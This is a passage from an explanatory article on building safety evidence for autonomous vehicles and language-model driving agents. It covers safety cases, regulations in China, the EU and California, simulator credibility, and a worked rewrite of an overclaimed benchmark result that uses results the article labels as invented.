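They also show why the 3/*n* rule can be too optimistic for a fleet. The 13 incursions in April and May happened on three days. Cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same place, so a hundred cars passing one set of cones are not a hundred independent tests. To show with 95% confidence that a repaired system enters fewer than one closure in 1,000, Waymo would need about 3,000 different closures without an incursion. Simulation could supply many of these if the cars react to simulated cones as they do to real ones.

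The DMV wants evidence that Waymo's cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards before it lifts the restriction. As of mid-November, it had set no date for lifting it.

### Building a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Waymo uses one to decide whether a new version is ready for release, then uses the version's crash record to check whether the decision was sound. The crash record can't inform the release decision because a new version doesn't have one yet.

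The argument starts with a broad claim and divides it into smaller ones that evidence can support or refute. For the stopped truck, part of a safety case might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer knows how often the car will meet stopped vehicles | Driving logs from the intended area | The logs omit night driving |
| The agent brakes or goes round them safely | Closed-loop tests with many vehicles, speeds and types of weather | It fails when the truck stands sideways |
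| It does so on the car's own computer | Tests with the clock running, then track tests | A slow decision delays braking by a second |
| The simulator predicts the track results | Paired runs with predictions published in advance | The agent passes in simulation but hits the dummy truck |
| The company will notice remaining faults | Monitoring of hard braking and near misses after release | Nobody reviews near misses without contact |

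The safety argument is only as good as its list of hazards, which language models can help to write. *A Survey on the Application of Large Language Models in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a case study at Qualcomm on automatic emergency braking, in which language models helped to identify 20% more hazardous scenarios than manual methods. Other studies in the survey found inaccuracies that experts had to correct. A longer list is useful only if the added hazards are real, and it may still omit some that cause serious crashes.

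### What regulators ask for

China published its first mandatory safety standard for automated driving systems, GB 44721-2026, on 30 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. *自动驾驶技术的安全性如何？* (车市新探, 2026), a post by a Chinese motoring channel, summarises its requirements. A system must drive at least as well as a qualified and attentive human driver and must not create unreasonable risks. The manufacturer submits a safety case with its hazard analysis, operating limits, responses to faults and test data. Inspectors examine the safety case and the company's safety processes, and confirmatory tests check the system itself. The manufacturer must finish this validation before delivery and may not use customers' cars for testing.

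An attentive driver is a stricter standard than the average driver in crash statistics, which include drunk and distracted drivers. This standard is also harder to use in road tests, because nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive. Waymo uses a similar reference driver in its collision-avoidance tests, but says it cannot readily calculate a crash rate for such a driver. With simulated or staged emergencies, an evaluator can give the agent and an attentive driver the same situation and compare their responses.

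The EU's 2022 regulation on the approval of fully automated vehicles, number 2022/1426, accepts simulation as evidence but requires manufacturers to show that the simulator is credible. The assessment covers five properties:

- capability: what the simulator can represent, and the risks of relying on it
- accuracy: how well it reproduces measured data
- correctness: whether its data and algorithms are sound
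- usability: whether the people who run it have the right training and procedures
- fitness for purpose: whether it suits this system and its operating conditions

United Nations guidelines for validating automated driving use the same five properties. The guidelines combine virtual tests with track tests, road tests, an audit of the manufacturer and monitoring after release.

A credibility assessment has to check each property for the particular claim. A CARLA installation might reproduce a car's braking distance to within 10 centimetres and still be unfit for a claim about the stopped truck, because the simulation pauses while the agent computes. Bench2Drive scores the agent and does not test the simulator, so passing it does not show that the simulator is credible.

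California requires manufacturers to complete a minimum amount of road testing before they can apply to deploy autonomous vehicles. The state approved new rules in April 2026 after two rounds of changes, which the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* records. Manufacturers of light vehicles must complete 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). For heavy vehicles, each stage is 500,000 miles.

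At the human crash rates that Teoh and colleagues measured, an ordinary driver would have an 82% chance of covering 50,000 miles without a police-reported crash and a 93% chance of avoiding an injury crash. A test of this length can therefore expose a very bad system, but completing it without a crash cannot show that a car is as safe as a human driver.

At the federal level, much of the evidence comes after deployment, through crash reports and recalls. In June 2025, NHTSA brought its reporting threshold closer to the one for human drivers, which should make comparisons easier. Teoh and colleagues also want companies to report their mileage by month and location, separately for driverless and supervised driving. Without those figures, regulators cannot tell whether a company has many crashes because its cars are dangerous or because they drive a lot.

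### How much of the case simulation can carry

Supporters of large-scale simulation argue that proving safety through distance alone is impractical. Zhao and colleagues make this argument and say that testing selected scenarios is more efficient. Kalra and Paddock also concluded that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries. GlobalSpec reports that they suggested supplementing it with methods including simulators, scenario tests and pilot studies. A simulator can also repeat an emergency after every software update without putting anyone at risk.

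Simulation can add evidence about deaths that Waymo's road record cannot yet provide. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its own system in place of one of the drivers. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. But a set of human crashes may not include mistakes that only the software makes, such as a whole group of cars following each other into a construction zone.

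According to 界面's *英伟达推出自动驾驶安全评估框架，奔驰、沃尔沃等车企加速布局L3及L4自动驾驶* (2026), NVIDIA, one of the companies behind the AlpaSim competition, announced a framework on 21 October 2026 called Halos SAFE that combines simulation with software and hardware tests, road tests and fleet monitoring. Standard scenarios and measurements are meant to make the evidence traceable, so a reviewer could follow a claim about braking, for example, back to the tests behind it.

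The intermediate tests are especially useful for language-model agents. In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the car's own computer processes simulated camera images, which shows whether the agent decides in time. If an agent passes only when it runs on a large server, this test can reveal the problem before the car reaches a track. In a vehicle-in-the-loop test, a real car responds to partly virtual surroundings, such as a simulated truck.

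The argument for putting road evidence first is that a simulator contains only the hazards its builders included, and can give false confidence even about those. Running more simulated miles makes an estimate more precise but does not correct these errors. Few studies have checked whether simulator results predict a language-model agent's failures on the road.

Collecting road evidence puts people at risk, because they share the road with the car before its safety is established. Waymo cites a RAND study in which releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. That argument assumes the cars are already safer, which is still in question for a new agent. A safety driver reduces the risk, but then the tests measure the agent and the safety driver together, and evaluators have to judge what would have happened if the driver had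 not intervened.

The disagreement is easier to settle for one hazard than for safety as a whole. For the stopped truck, developers can compare simulation with track tests and, if the two agree, use the simulator to test thousands more variants. They can't make that comparison for unknown hazards, so that part of the case needs supervised road driving, then a limited release in which the company monitors near misses and can withdraw the cars quickly, as Waymo did on the freeways. A developer with strong simulation evidence could reasonably ask to shorten the supervised period, but not to skip it.

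### Rewriting an overclaim

Suppose a developer announces: "Agent X is safe. It scored 90% on the benchmark." The reader cannot tell whether 90 is a Driving Score or a success rate, which version of the agent drove, or what happened on the other routes. Even a 10% failure rate on short simulated routes would be alarming if it applied to a real street. Here is a version that the evidence could support, with invented results:

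> Agent X, version 2.3, with one front camera and its standard prompt and controller, drove the 220 Bench2Drive routes three times in CARLA under the March 2026 rules. The simulator paused while the agent computed. The agent completed an average of 198 routes per run without an infraction (90%, with a margin of error of about 4 percentage points from the choice of routes), and hit 9 vehicles and 1 pedestrian per run. In 300 other CARLA scenes, each with a different stationary vehicle ahead, in daylight and at up to 54 km/h, it caused a collision in 6 (2%, 95% interval 0.7% to 4.3%). This rose to 24 (8%, interval 5% to 12%) when the simulation kept running while the agent computed at the speed of the car's own computer. The developer has not tested this version at night, in rain, near roadworks or emergency vehicles, or in a real car. These results do not provide a crash rate for public roads.

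The second paragraph of this statement is the most useful for the stopped truck. With the simulator paused, the interval's upper limit, 4.3%, is below 5%, so the results support the claim that the agent avoids an at-fault collision in at least 95 of 100 simulated runs. Without the pause, the whole interval is at or above 5%, and the claim no longer holds. The developer would have to make the agent respond faster, or limit it to lower speeds and repeat the test, before taking it to a track.
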